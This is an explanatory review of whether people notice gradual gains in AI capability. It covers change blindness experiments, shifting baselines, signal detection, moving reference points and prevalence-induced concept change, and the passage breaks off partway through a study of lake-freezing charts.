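# Can people perceive gradual change in AI capability? Change blindness, shifting baselines and the detection of AI trends

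## What would it mean to miss a gradual change in AI capability?

Most new versions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are only somewhat better than the ones they replace, but over a year or two the small improvements add up to a large one. Psychologists know that people can overlook a big difference that arrives slowly, that their sense of what is normal drifts with recent experience, and that they tend to expect growth to continue in a straight line even when it compounds. It is less clear how much any of this happens with AI. The answer matters because users, companies and governments decide how much to rely on these systems, and what to guard against, partly from their impression of what the systems can do and how fast that is changing.

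A *capability* is what an AI system can do under stated conditions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, defines the word similarly but includes how competently the system performs the task. The conditions matter because a model may solve a mathematics problem when it can use a calculator program and work through many intermediate steps, but fail the same problem without them. Capability is also uneven. Leading systems in early 2026 could answer expert science questions but could still miscount the objects in a picture, so "AI got better" always means that it got better at particular tasks. Capability also differs from adoption, which is how many people use a system, because a model can gain an ability that hardly anyone tries.

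A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Because the tasks stay the same, scores from 2024 and 2026 can be compared directly, unlike memories from those years. But a score can be inflated if the model's training data included the questions, and Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. A *forecast* is a claim about the future that is specific enough for events to show whether it was right. For example, "Some AI system will score 90% on this benchmark by the end of next year" is a forecast, but "AI will keep improving" is too vague to be one.

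### Why progress arrives in small steps

AI progress has not always reached the public gradually. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and followed it with GPT-4 34 months later. The first ChatGPT, released in late 2022, ran on technology that was already nearly a year old. Much of the public therefore encountered several years of progress within a few months. After GPT-4, competing companies began to release models almost as soon as they had trained them.

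Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led that scale for about a year. Since it lost the lead in early 2024, the top place has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's report on Epoch's data. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted five changes of the "best" model around November 2025, though he added that the judgment of which was best depended mostly on vibes.

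Epoch's scores for four successive leading models show how someone could miss a gradual change. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and its o1 scored 142.7 in December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in mid-April. The last two gains are so small that the margins of error of neighbouring models overlap, and someone who compared each model only with the one before it could reasonably doubt that anything had changed. But over the seven months from o1-mini to o3, the top score rose by more than ten points, and the two models' margins of error do not come close to overlapping.

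Progress can be fast even when each step is small. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024, roughly when models stopped holding the top score for long periods, than before it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* that progress had felt slower for a while because releases were so frequent and each step was smaller. A small step can also have a large effect. Willison (2026) wrote that two models from November 2025 were only incrementally better, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", beyond which many harder programming problems came within reach.

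### Three different errors

Describing people as "not seeing" AI progress conflates three errors, and a person can make any one of them without the other two. The translator, manager and planner below are invented.

A translator corrects machine-made drafts every working day. In January she makes about twelve corrections a page and in December about four, but no week looks different from the week before, and when a colleague asks whether the software has changed she says that it has not. This is a failure to notice. Psychologists call it change blindness, a term from laboratory experiments in which people overlook large alterations to a scene in front of them. There is a loose real-life parallel in *November Inflection* (2026), where a programmer of almost four decades' standing recalls writing a final line of code by hand sometime in late 2025, unaware that it was the final one. (Nobody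 can recognise a last time while it is happening, and the change was in the programmer's habits, so the parallel should not carry much weight.)

Suppose a manager scores her firm's AI assistant out of ten every quarter and gives it a 7 four times in a row. She knows that the newest version handles requests that last spring's version could not, and she would immediately choose the new one if she saw the two side by side. But to her, a 7 means "about what I expect from such a tool", and that reference point has risen with every version. Anyone who read only her scores would conclude that the assistant had not improved.

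The choice of reference point also shaped the argument over GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Alex Wilkins of *New Scientist*, quoted in Obsolete, wrote that on many benchmarks its gain over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. Epoch AI compared the same two intervals and found dramatic gains in both. Epoch called its method naive, and it used the benchmarks that were prominent in each period, so the benchmarks differed between the two intervals. Both comparisons measured GPT-5 against GPT-4, while a user who compared it with the best model of the previous month was measuring a different change.

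The third case concerns the future. A planner logs the longest job that an AI system can finish unaided, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Two years ago the figure was one hour, last year it was two, and now it is four. He has noticed every change, and his baseline has not shifted. Because the figure rose by two hours in the past year, he adds two hours for each year to come and expects ten hours in three years' time. If he had assumed that it would keep doubling every year, he would have expected 32. Which forecast is closer depends on whether the doubling lasts, and a planner who simply assumed that it would could overestimate just as badly.

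The remedies differ too. Comparing an old draft with a new one would immediately correct the translator's error, but it wouldn't help the planner, who already knows the past. The manager needs a written standard that stays the same from quarter to quarter, or needs to ask "which of these two is better?" instead of "how good is this?" Evidence for one error is therefore not evidence for another. If a survey found that users' satisfaction stayed flat while systems improved, the result would be equally consistent with the manager's error and the translator's, and only a direct comparison of old and new systems would distinguish them.

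### Misses and false alarms

People can also see an improvement where there was none. In signal detection theory, reporting a change that did not happen is a *false alarm*, and failing to report a real one is a *miss*. Radar researchers developed the method in the early 1950s, and psychologists soon adopted it (Anderson, 2015, *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*).

Suppose a company announces 200 updates to a chatbot as a test. In 100 of them it installs a better model, and in the other 100 it changes only the version number. After each update, a cautious reviewer and an eager one, neither of whom knows which kind it was, say whether the chatbot has improved.

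| | Reviewer reports an improvement | Reviewer reports no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Model improved (100 updates)** | Hits: cautious 50, eager 84 | Misses: cautious 50, eager 16 |
| **Model did not improve (100 updates)** | False alarms: cautious 16, eager 50 | Correct rejections: cautious 84, eager 50 |

The eager reviewer and the cautious one each give the right answer 134 times out of 200. The eager reviewer catches more of the real improvements, 84 against 50, but also reports more improvements that never happened, 50 against 16. Counting only the real improvements each one catches would therefore make the eager reviewer look like the better observer.

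To separate sharpness from readiness to speak, psychologists calculate *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. The cautious reviewer's d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1, and the eager reviewer's is 1 − 0 = 1. Someone who answered at random would score 0, however often they said yes. The two reviewers are equally sensitive and differ only in their *criterion*, the amount of evidence they want before they report a change. A reviewer who lowers their criterion misses fewer changes but raises more false alarms.

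Anderson also invents a less tidy case, in which a spiritualist and a sceptic listen to 100 sound clips, half of them containing a very faint voice. The spiritualist hears a voice in 92% of the clips that have one and in 48% of those that do not, while the sceptic hears one in 58% and 9%. Although the spiritualist detects more of the voices, their sensitivity is slightly lower, at 1.46 against 1.54. According to Anderson, real experiments have similarly found that believers in the paranormal report more patterns in noise than sceptics do, but are no better at telling pattern from noise.

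People can shift their criterion to suit the stakes, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, and often they should. A safety tester who fears overlooking a dangerous capability has reason to report a change on little evidence, while a purchasing manager who has sat through many sales pitches has reason to wait for more.

A list of correct calls about AI therefore proves little, because a commentator can avoid ever missing a breakthrough by calling every release one, or avoid false alarms by dismissing every release. A fair assessment has to count both misses and false alarms. In *GPT-5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, describes something close to a false alarm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called r1, and many people took it as proof that China had caught up. In his view, r1 was a good but ordinary model, substantially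 behind the best, and people overrated it because its style was unfamiliar.

Using the table also requires knowing which updates were real improvements. An experimenter in a laboratory knows because they made the changes. For commercial AI systems, people have to rely on benchmarks or other measurements, and critics dispute those too.

### Old and new outputs side by side

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, made an early use of the term "change blindness" for AI in *Change blindness* (2024), an essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He had started the newsletter just before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Twenty-one months later, he gave old prompts to new systems. He had originally given "Otter on a plane using wifi" to Midjourney, then the best image generator. This time he used Flux, a newer one, and animated the result with another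 program. He also gave a service called Suno a slightly shortened version of a song description that Google had used to demonstrate its MusicLM system eighteen months earlier, and kept the first result.

For text, Mollick used a challenge from the English translation of a 1965 book by the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem. The task is to write a six-line rhyming poem about a haircut, using only words that begin with S. GPT-3's attempts, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern had collected, broke the rule and made no sense. In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 succeeded, and Mollick found no other model that did.

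A comparison like this does not rely on memory, because the AI picture from 2022 is on the screen above the new one. Dozens of small steps appear as a single large one. The comparison can also establish that a capability exists, since one correct poem shows that a system can write such a poem.

Mollick's comparison is much weaker as a measurement. He chose single outputs and showed their dates, so readers knew which ones ought to look better. One bad poem does not show how often GPT-3 would have failed. Midjourney and Flux come from different companies, so the otter images show how the best available tool changed, not how any one system improved. The haircut poem had been in print for decades, and a newer model could have been trained on it. Two snapshots also don't show how capability changed between them. Mollick thought that language models had "seemed a bit stuck" at GPT-4's level since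 2023, which would mean that progress in text was rapid and then stalled.

The essay also did not test whether anyone was blind to change. Every pair in it belongs in the upper row of the table, where something really changed, and Mollick did not ask his readers beforehand what they had noticed. To test for blindness, a researcher would have to hide the dates, mix in pairs of outputs from the same model, and count false alarms as well as hits.

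Repeating a prompt at every release at least shows the intermediate steps. Willison asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Mollick returned to the exercise in November 2025 with a post called "Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3", which Willison (2025) quoted.

### The boiling frog

Warnings about gradual change often include the false story that a frog will jump out of boiling water but stay in slowly warming water until it cooks. In fact, a frog that lands in boiling water dies, and one in slowly warming water leaves if it can.

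Modern zoologists reject the story that a frog will sit in slowly heated water until it dies, although in a few German experiments in the 1870s frogs reportedly sat still under very slow heating. In *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020) placed young American bullfrogs one at a time in a metal container with a heating element around it and a half-open lid that a frog could easily move. All 15 fully hydrated frogs got out, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, about one degree below the point at which other hydrated frogs in the study could no longer right themselves when turned over. Heating rates ranged from 0.17 to 0.87 °C a minute and made no detectable difference to the temperature at which frogs left. Eight frogs stayed and died, all from a group of 15 that the researchers had first dried out to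 80% of their hydrated weight.

Whether people miss gradual change is a separate question, because the healthy bullfrogs responded to a fixed level of heat, however gradually they reached it. Someone who judges each AI system by the one before has no such fixed level. There is some evidence that people can behave like the frog in the story. Smithsonian magazine's *It Only Takes a Few Years for Perceptions of Extreme Weather* reports on a study of Twitter posts in which people stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after two to eight years. The study's lead author, Frances Moore, called this "a true boiling-frog effect".

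## Why do people miss slow changes in plain view?

Noticing a change requires some knowledge of how things were before. Sudden changes take little effort to notice. If a lamp vanishes from a room while someone is looking, a brief flicker at that spot, which psychologists call a *transient*, draws the person's attention there.

Experimenters first produced change blindness by altering a picture during a blink, an eye movement or a blank screen lasting about a tenth of a second. The whole view flickered at once, so the flicker at the altered spot didn't stand out.

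A slow change produces no noticeable flicker, because each moment looks almost exactly like the one before. To notice the change, the viewer has to compare the present view with a memory of an earlier one. The viewer may miss it because they never stored the relevant detail, because they lost it or replaced it with something newer, or because they remember it well enough but never make the comparison. Psychologists still disagree about which of these failures matters most.

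### A twelve-second fade

Until 2000, every published demonstration of change blindness involved some interruption, and most researchers assumed that one was necessary. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) tested that assumption in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, using pairs of photographs. In some pairs an object appeared or disappeared, and in others an object or area changed colour. To check that the changes were easy to see, the researchers showed nine people each photograph for a quarter of a second, replaced it instantly with the altered version, and asked them to click on what had changed.

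Other participants also had to look for a change and click on it. They either watched the first photograph dissolve into the second over 12 seconds, or saw the first for about 11 seconds, then a blank grey screen for a quarter of a second, then the second. A further group saw only one photograph from each pair and guessed what the researchers might have changed.

| What people saw | Object changes found | Colour changes found |
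|---|---|---|
| Instant swap | 97% (9 people) | 92% (the same 9) |
| 12-second fade | 64% (11 people) | 31% (12 people) |
| Blank screen between photographs | 57% (13 people) | 41% (12 people) |
| One photograph only (guessing) | 16% (11 people) | 20% (12 people) |

People who saw nothing still had to click somewhere, so some correct clicks were lucky guesses. If viewers of the fade guessed as well as the guessing group whenever they missed a colour change, they saw only about 14% of the colour changes and guessed the rest of the 31% they got right.

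Changes were clearly much harder to spot with the fade than with the instant swap, but the comparison with the blank screen is less clear. For objects, the difference between 64% and 57% was not statistically reliable, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. For colours, people did worse with the fade than with the blank screen, but the result barely met the usual cut-off for statistical reliability (p = 0.049, against a cut-off of 0.05). There was stronger evidence that the results differed between objects and colours (p = 0.009). Simons and colleagues suggest that a half-faded object is noticeable because it is see-through, while every stage of a colour fade looks like a colour the object could have. Larger changes were not reliably easier to find in either experiment, although some covered around a tenth of the picture.

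Partway through a pilot study of the colour fades, one woman began to study each picture at the start, close her eyes, and open them when the fade had finished. She had realised that the changes were not catching her attention, so she tried to remember the colours instead. Simons and colleagues do not report her score, but there are good reasons to expect this to work. She could not see the intermediate colours, so she compared the first colour directly with the last, when the difference was greatest. She also had to memorise the picture, which people watching a fade may not do if they expect any visible change to catch their attention. In effect, she turned the fade into the blank-screen test, in which other people found 41% of the colour changes.

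### Larger experiments

Those groups were small. In *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) analysed reports from 923 people who had each watched one 20-second cartoon video online. In each video, a large area near the centre, such as a car or a floor, changed colour over 16 seconds, and one to three other details each changed within a second. The researchers told people to look for changes and afterwards asked them to describe any they had noticed. People reported 44% of the quick changes but only 12% of the slow ones.

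People could tell the colours apart. In three of the videos nobody noticed the slow change from yellow to orange, but when Frey and colleagues made the same change happen quickly, nearly 80% of a new group noticed it. The researchers also removed the other, quick changes in the videos, which could have been distracting people from the slow one. The 58 people who watched three of these videos each still reported only 4 of the 174 colour changes.

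Repeated questions did not put people on their guard either. In two further experiments, participants watched five videos in a row and the researchers asked about changes after each. Only 3 of 82 people in one experiment and 1 of 50 in the other ever reported a slow change, and none of the four caught a second. (The researchers had deliberately chosen videos that had fooled everyone before, so these rates are lower than one would expect for slow changes in general.)

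Some people may have seen a little more than they reported. They had to describe the change in words, which takes more confidence than clicking on a likely spot. In a later experiment by the same group, 308 people watched versions in which the colour stayed the same, and none reported a colour change. The many misses could therefore reflect caution about reporting a change as well as difficulty seeing it.

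### What viewers remember

That later experiment was part of *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024), which investigated what people can still remember when a slow change ends. As soon as the video finished, the researchers covered the picture, for some people with plain grey, which leaves the last visual impression mostly intact, and for others with a busy cartoon, which disrupts it. The picture then returned, and people judged whether the coloured area matched what they had seen just before the cover. In the main experiment, 417 people saw the area in its starting colour, its final colour or an unrelated colour.

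People accepted the final colour more often than the starting one after the grey cover, so they briefly had a fairly precise memory of the latest view. After the cartoon, they accepted those two colours about equally often and the unrelated colour less often, so the memory they still had was too coarse to distinguish, say, yellow from orange. The experiment in which nothing changed colour supports this, because after the cartoon people accepted a similar colour that had never appeared about as readily as the one they had just watched for 20 seconds.

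Only 14 of the 417 people in the main experiment described the slow change or gave an answer that might have referred to it, even though the researchers had just asked them about the area that changed. Frey and colleagues conclude that comparing memories might not have helped, because the precise memory fades too soon and the lasting one is too vague. The contrast between the two memories is somewhat uncertain, because the type of cover had a statistically reliable effect on the pattern of answers in their first experiment but not in the larger second one.

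Many people who miss a slow change probably never compare what they see now with what they saw earlier. In earlier videos by Frey and colleagues, about three quarters of viewers failed to report a slow change from blue to yellow, even though a vague memory should be enough to tell those colours apart. This is some evidence that vague memory is not the whole explanation. Frey and colleagues propose testing this in future with slow changes between very different colours.

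People may also not see the present colour accurately. In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) showed people a cartoon couch that slowly changed hue for up to 40 seconds, then asked them to pick its colour from a colour wheel. In one experiment, the question appeared while the couch was still on the screen. Of the 198 people analysed, 78% said they had not noticed a change. Their choices leaned towards the couch's earlier colours by an average of 18 degrees on the wheel, and the error grew the longer they had watched. Psychologists call this pull of the recent past on present perception *serial dependence*. In *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence*, Manassi and Whitney (2022) had already found that what people saw up to 15 seconds ago can make a changing object look unchanged.

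In the next experiment the couch suddenly turned into a boat of the same colour just as the question appeared. The average error fell to about 6 degrees, and 53% of 185 new participants said they had noticed the couch's colour change. Frey and Whitney acknowledge that some of them may have meant the change from couch to boat. The smaller error is better evidence than the 53%. It suggests that people's perception of the couch's colour was biased towards its earlier colours, and that the new object partly removed this bias. Frey and Whitney present the bias as one possible cause of slow change blindness, and the experiments do not establish that it is the main one.

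### Confidence about noticing

People greatly overestimate how much they would notice. Levin and colleagues (2000) asked people to predict whether they would detect changes used in earlier change blindness experiments, such as one actor replacing another in a film. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) reports that people predicted they would be 83% accurate in detecting changes that only 11% of the original participants had noticed. Psychologists use the phrase in the paper's title for this failure to recognize one's own change blindness.

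People were still overconfident when they imagined a gap of more than an hour between the two views. After that long, no flicker would reveal the change, so they would have to remember the first view to notice it. But when researchers asked people to explain their predictions, fewer than 15% mentioned memory as an important factor, and some said changes would "just pop out".

Beck and colleagues also tested whether people understand how much it helps to be looking for a change. They showed students a scene for two seconds, then a brief blank screen, then the same scene with one object replaced. Some students were looking for changes, while others were searching for a pair of eyeglasses and did not expect the scene to change. Those looking for changes were better at noticing them, especially when the scene contained many objects. Other students, who only predicted how they would do, expected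 to do equally well either way. Their predictions improved when the researchers emphasised the difference between the two tasks.

People use their own experience to judge what others will notice. In *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, 22.5% of participants noticed a subtle change and 72.5% noticed an obvious one. Those who noticed the change gave much higher estimates of how likely other people were to notice it than those who missed it. These estimates did not differ reliably between the subtle and obvious changes.

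### How much of this applies to AI?

Nobody in these experiments judged an AI system, so applying the results to AI is an inference. Some of the explanations concern vision and probably do not apply to AI. Serial dependence in the couch experiments involved what people had seen within the past half-minute, and there is no reason to assume that last spring's chatbot affects how people perceive this month's in the same way.

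Rosenholtz (2020) gives another reason for caution in *Demystifying visual awareness*. People see less detail away from the centre of their gaze, especially in cluttered scenes, and Rosenholtz argues that this accounts for much of ordinary change blindness. In the supporting experiments, changes that took people a long time to find were also harder to see out of the corner of the eye, even when people knew exactly what would change. This explanation fits small details in busy photographs better than it fits a large couch in the middle of a screen. But to the extent that it is right, change blindness comes from a limit of eyesight that has no obvious equivalent in how people judge software.

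AI progress also differs from a smooth fade because it arrives in separate releases, but that alone may not make it easy to notice. In *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) rotated a scene one degree at a time, and people often came to accept a considerably different viewpoint as the original. People who had missed the whole gradual rotation reliably noticed when the scene returned to its first position in a single step. Each small step had apparently updated their memory of the scene without their realising it.

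The steps in that experiment were unannounced, whereas AI companies publicise their releases. An announcement attracts attention, as a flicker does, but it does not show users which of their own tasks, if any, the new system does better. Unlike a couch's colour, an AI system's capability is not in plain view, because users see it only in the tasks they give the system. Someone who uses a chatbot only to tidy up emails may see no difference between two versions because both do that equally well, even if the newer one is better at tasks that person has never tried.

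The parts about memory and confidence are more likely to carry over, because they do not depend on eyesight. The translator's corrections fell from about twelve a page to four, but unless she kept her old drafts, she has to compare today's with her memory of January's, and a memory such as "decent, but needs work" fits both. If she assumed that she would notice any real improvement, she probably did not count her corrections in January. She also has to remember the drafts for months, and the experiments suggest that people lose fine detail within seconds. She could plausibly miss the change, although office work gives her many more chances to notice it than a single 20-second video would.

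A version of the rotating-scene experiment could test this directly. Researchers could give one group of users a series of small, unannounced upgrades to an AI assistant while another group kept the original model. They would regularly ask both groups whether anything had changed, then switch the first group back to the original model in one step. If those users had reported no more changes than the second group during the upgrades but complained as soon as the old model returned, that would be good evidence of slow change blindness for AI.

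## How quickly does people's sense of normal move?

The colour experiments each lasted less than a minute. Over years, people can also lose track of change by judging the present against only the recent past, even though they may remember earlier years fairly well.

In a one-page essay from 1995, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how this could happen to a whole profession. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and they treat the smaller stocks as normal. Suppose a stock falls from 1,000 tonnes to 500 during one generation's careers, then to 250, then to 125. No generation sees more than half the fish disappear, although the total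 loss is almost 90%. Recovery targets shift too, because the third generation would count a return to 250 tonnes as a full recovery.

Pauly wanted scientists to take old anecdotes seriously as data. One of his examples was a colleague's grandfather, who fished between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and complained about the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets. In the essay, Pauly argued from examples and did not test what any scientist remembered.

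### Forgetting and never having known

*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways a baseline can move. In *generational amnesia*, younger people never learn what older people saw. In *personal amnesia*, someone who lived through a change forgets it and believes that things were always as they are now. The researchers argued that a proper test needs independent records, since an old person's memory of plentiful wildlife could be wrong. When they compared Yorkshire villagers' beliefs about local birds with survey data, they found signs of both kinds.

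*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) looked again at British birds and found mainly generational amnesia. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), only a few participants showed personal amnesia, meaning they knew how common the birds were now but remembered no change. Older people were more likely to know that house sparrows and tree pipits had declined and to support protecting them.

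The evidence on shifting baselines is thin, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, and some of it counts against the idea. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a study of environmental managers, found that experience had no significant effect on their beliefs about the current, maximum or target numbers of any species. The effects were too small to matter much in practice, even if a larger study could detect them. This is a problem for Pauly's argument, which was about professionals. Perhaps managers who work with written counts rely less on their own memories, though the study does not establish that.

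The two kinds of amnesia need different remedies. A reminder may help someone who has forgotten, but someone who never knew needs a record. With AI, a "generation" could be very short, since a person who first used a chatbot in 2026 has no memory of what chatbots were like in 2022.

### Two billion posts about the weather

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied what people thought worth mentioning, whereas the bird studies asked people what they remembered. Their paper, *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, is the research behind the "boiling-frog effect" on Twitter. They collected 2.18 billion posts by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted the posts containing weather words in each county each week.

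The researchers compared each week's temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and time of year. Some places and seasons had warmed a lot since then, while others had hardly warmed or had cooled. The researchers could therefore test whether people's reaction to the same departure from the old average depended on how often they had recently experienced it. The researchers also adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

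In the coldest quarter of the data, people posted more about the weather when a week was 3 °C colder than the old average. But in counties where that had happened for more than five years in a row, the extra posts disappeared. Weather from two to eight years earlier reduced people's reactions, and weather from two to four years earlier had the largest effect. Hot, humid weather seemed to become unremarkable even faster, although that estimate was less precise.

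People might stop mentioning unusual weather because it no longer bothers them, for instance after they buy air conditioners or warmer coats. Moore and colleagues call this adaptation. The alternative is normalisation, in which the weather bothers people as much as before but no longer surprises them.

To tell adaptation from normalisation, the researchers used two programs that score positive and negative language to measure the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. If people had adapted, their mood should have recovered as they stopped talking about the temperature. Instead, unusually cold or hot, humid weather still went with more negative posts after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on it. That fits normalisation much better than adaptation, though the mood of a tweet is only a rough measure of how much the weather harms someone.

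People who stopped posting about unusual temperatures may still have noticed them. Someone can know that summers are hotter than they used to be and see no point in posting about it again, much as the manager who gives every version of her AI assistant a 7 would still choose the newest one. However, Moore and colleagues found that people's belief in climate change, county by county, was related to how unusual recent temperatures were against the moving baseline, even after accounting for warming since the 1980s, though they describe this result as preliminary. News coverage may also affect what people comment on, and storms or floods may stay remarkable for longer than average temperatures do.

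### A formula for a moving reference point

In *Adaptation-Level Theory* (1964), the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge things against an internal level that blends present and past experience. A simple formula for a reference point that follows experience is:

r_new = r + λ(x − r)

Here x is the current level of something, such as the quality of a tool, and r is the observer's reference point when they encounter it. λ (lambda) is the share of the gap between them that the observer closes in each period. If λ is 0, the reference point never moves, and if λ is 1, it fully catches up with x each period. The observer's impression depends on the gap, x − r, and not on x itself.

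Suppose the level rises by g every period. After the observer adjusts, a fraction (1 − λ) of the old gap remains, and the next rise adds g to it:

new gap = (1 − λ) × old gap + g

The gap d stops changing when d = (1 − λ)d + g, which simplifies to d = g/λ. The level x does not appear in the answer.

In the example below, λ is 0.25 and the level and the reference point both start at 0. The level rises by 1 each period up to period 20, and by 2 each period after that.

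| Period | Level | Reference point | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| 21 | 22 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 30 | 23.0 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 40 | 32.2 | 7.8 |

The level doubles between periods 10 and 20, but the gap barely changes because it is settling at 1/0.25 = 4, where it would stay however high the level climbed. An observer who reported only how impressive the tool felt would give almost the same answer in period 20 as in period 100. But when growth doubles, the gap immediately starts to widen towards 2/0.25 = 8, so the observer can still notice acceleration even after losing track of the level.

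The observer would also notice a slowdown. If growth fell from 1 to 0.5, the gap would shrink from 4 towards 2, and they would become less impressed by the tool even though it was still improving.

When λ is 0.25, the reference point is a weighted average of past levels whose average age is four periods. In effect, the observer compares today with four periods ago.

Moore and colleagues built a similar reference point from their data, a weighted average of the weather two to eight years earlier. If that weather were four years old on average and the climate warmed by 0.05 °C a year, a typical year would feel only 0.2 °C warmer than normal, whether in 2030 or 2090. They applied their own weights to 40 simulations of the 21st century with high greenhouse gas emissions. The warming was very large relative to 1981–2010 but only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, and in 26% of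 years the weather was cooler than people would have expected.

The gap stays constant only if growth is steady on the scale the observer perceives. If a tool's quality compounds at a fixed rate, the gap keeps growing for an observer who responds to absolute amounts but stays constant for one who responds to percentages. Helson averaged past experience on a logarithmic scale, which treats equal percentage changes as equal steps. The value of λ for AI users is also unknown, so the example shows how a moving reference point could hide progress, but not how much it does hide.

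### Bad news needs less evidence

Fish stocks and the climate have been getting worse, whereas AI systems have mostly been getting better. People seem to judge decline and improvement differently. In *The tipping point of perceived change* (2017), Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein asked how many small signs people need before they conclude that something has changed. Across ten studies, they found that people "demand less evidence to diagnose lasting decline than lasting improvement", as quoted by ArtsJournal.

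A few bad grades or gained pounds were enough for participants to decide that someone's intellect or health had changed, but they tended to dismiss equivalent signs of improvement as flukes. People also found the same graphs of the economy and public health more meaningful when the researchers presented them as showing decline. Several of the scenarios were imaginary, but in one study participants were more willing to bet real money that bad luck would continue than that good luck would.

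O'Brien and Klein found the same pattern in judgments of moral character, according to Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point*. People needed more evidence to conclude that someone had changed for the better than for the worse.

People appear to need less evidence to report a decline than an improvement, which in signal detection terms is a lower criterion for decline. Someone watching a system that improves unevenly will therefore tend to miss real improvements and see declines that haven't happened. The asymmetry could also make a moving reference point more misleading, if people mistake slower improvement for decline.

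### When clear cases become rare

People's standards can also move because the mix of cases they see changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. About half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then gradually fell to as little as 6%. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. The other students, whose share of blue dots stayed the same, did not change their judgments.

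This happened even when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they instructed people to be consistent and offered them money for it, and when blue dots became rare suddenly instead of gradually. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and people called fewer dots blue.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern in judgments unrelated to colour. In one study, people looked at 800 computer-generated faces, and as threatening faces became rare, they began to call more neutral faces threatening. In another, participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A reviewer like this could see the number of serious problems fall sharply and still report about as many problems as before. Similarly, people might start to count smaller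 faults in AI answers as failures once serious faults became rare.

The effect is less general than these seven studies suggest, and feedback can reverse it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), novices classified white blood cells as normal or abnormal, and the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% partway through. Twelve of the novices began with a round in which the computer told them after each cell whether they were right. As abnormal cells became rarer in that round, these novices became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, the opposite of what the students did with the dots. In a later round without feedback, their criterion for calling a cell abnormal hardly moved (0.89 before the share fell and 0.91 after).

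Lyu and colleagues also describe three earlier experiments in which people judged, without feedback, whether two photographs showed the same person. One found that people became more willing to give the rarer answer, one found a small effect in that direction, and one found no significant change. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that people's idea of mental illness widened as clear symptoms became rarer, but the effects were small.

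*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, reviews two further limits. When people judged body size, the category widened for women's bodies but not for men's. Levari found in 2022 that the effect shrank or disappeared when the rarer cases also became more extreme, so that an ambiguous case kept its place relative to the others.

These results suggest that categories are most likely to widen when the boundary is vague and nobody tells people the right answer. Those conditions would apply more to someone judging the style of an AI-written letter than to someone who runs AI-written code and sees whether it works.

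### Did the lake freeze?

If gradual change makes little impression on people, presenting the same trend differently might help. The idea for one test of this came from Princeton, New Jersey, where Grace Liu, an undergraduate, searched newspaper archives and talked to long-term residents about the local lake. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, people used to skate on the lake regularly, but it had not frozen for several years in a row.

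In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 799 people. In the first, participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and saw one of two charts covering 1939 to 2019. One showed the average winter temperature, and the other showed only whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two datasets.

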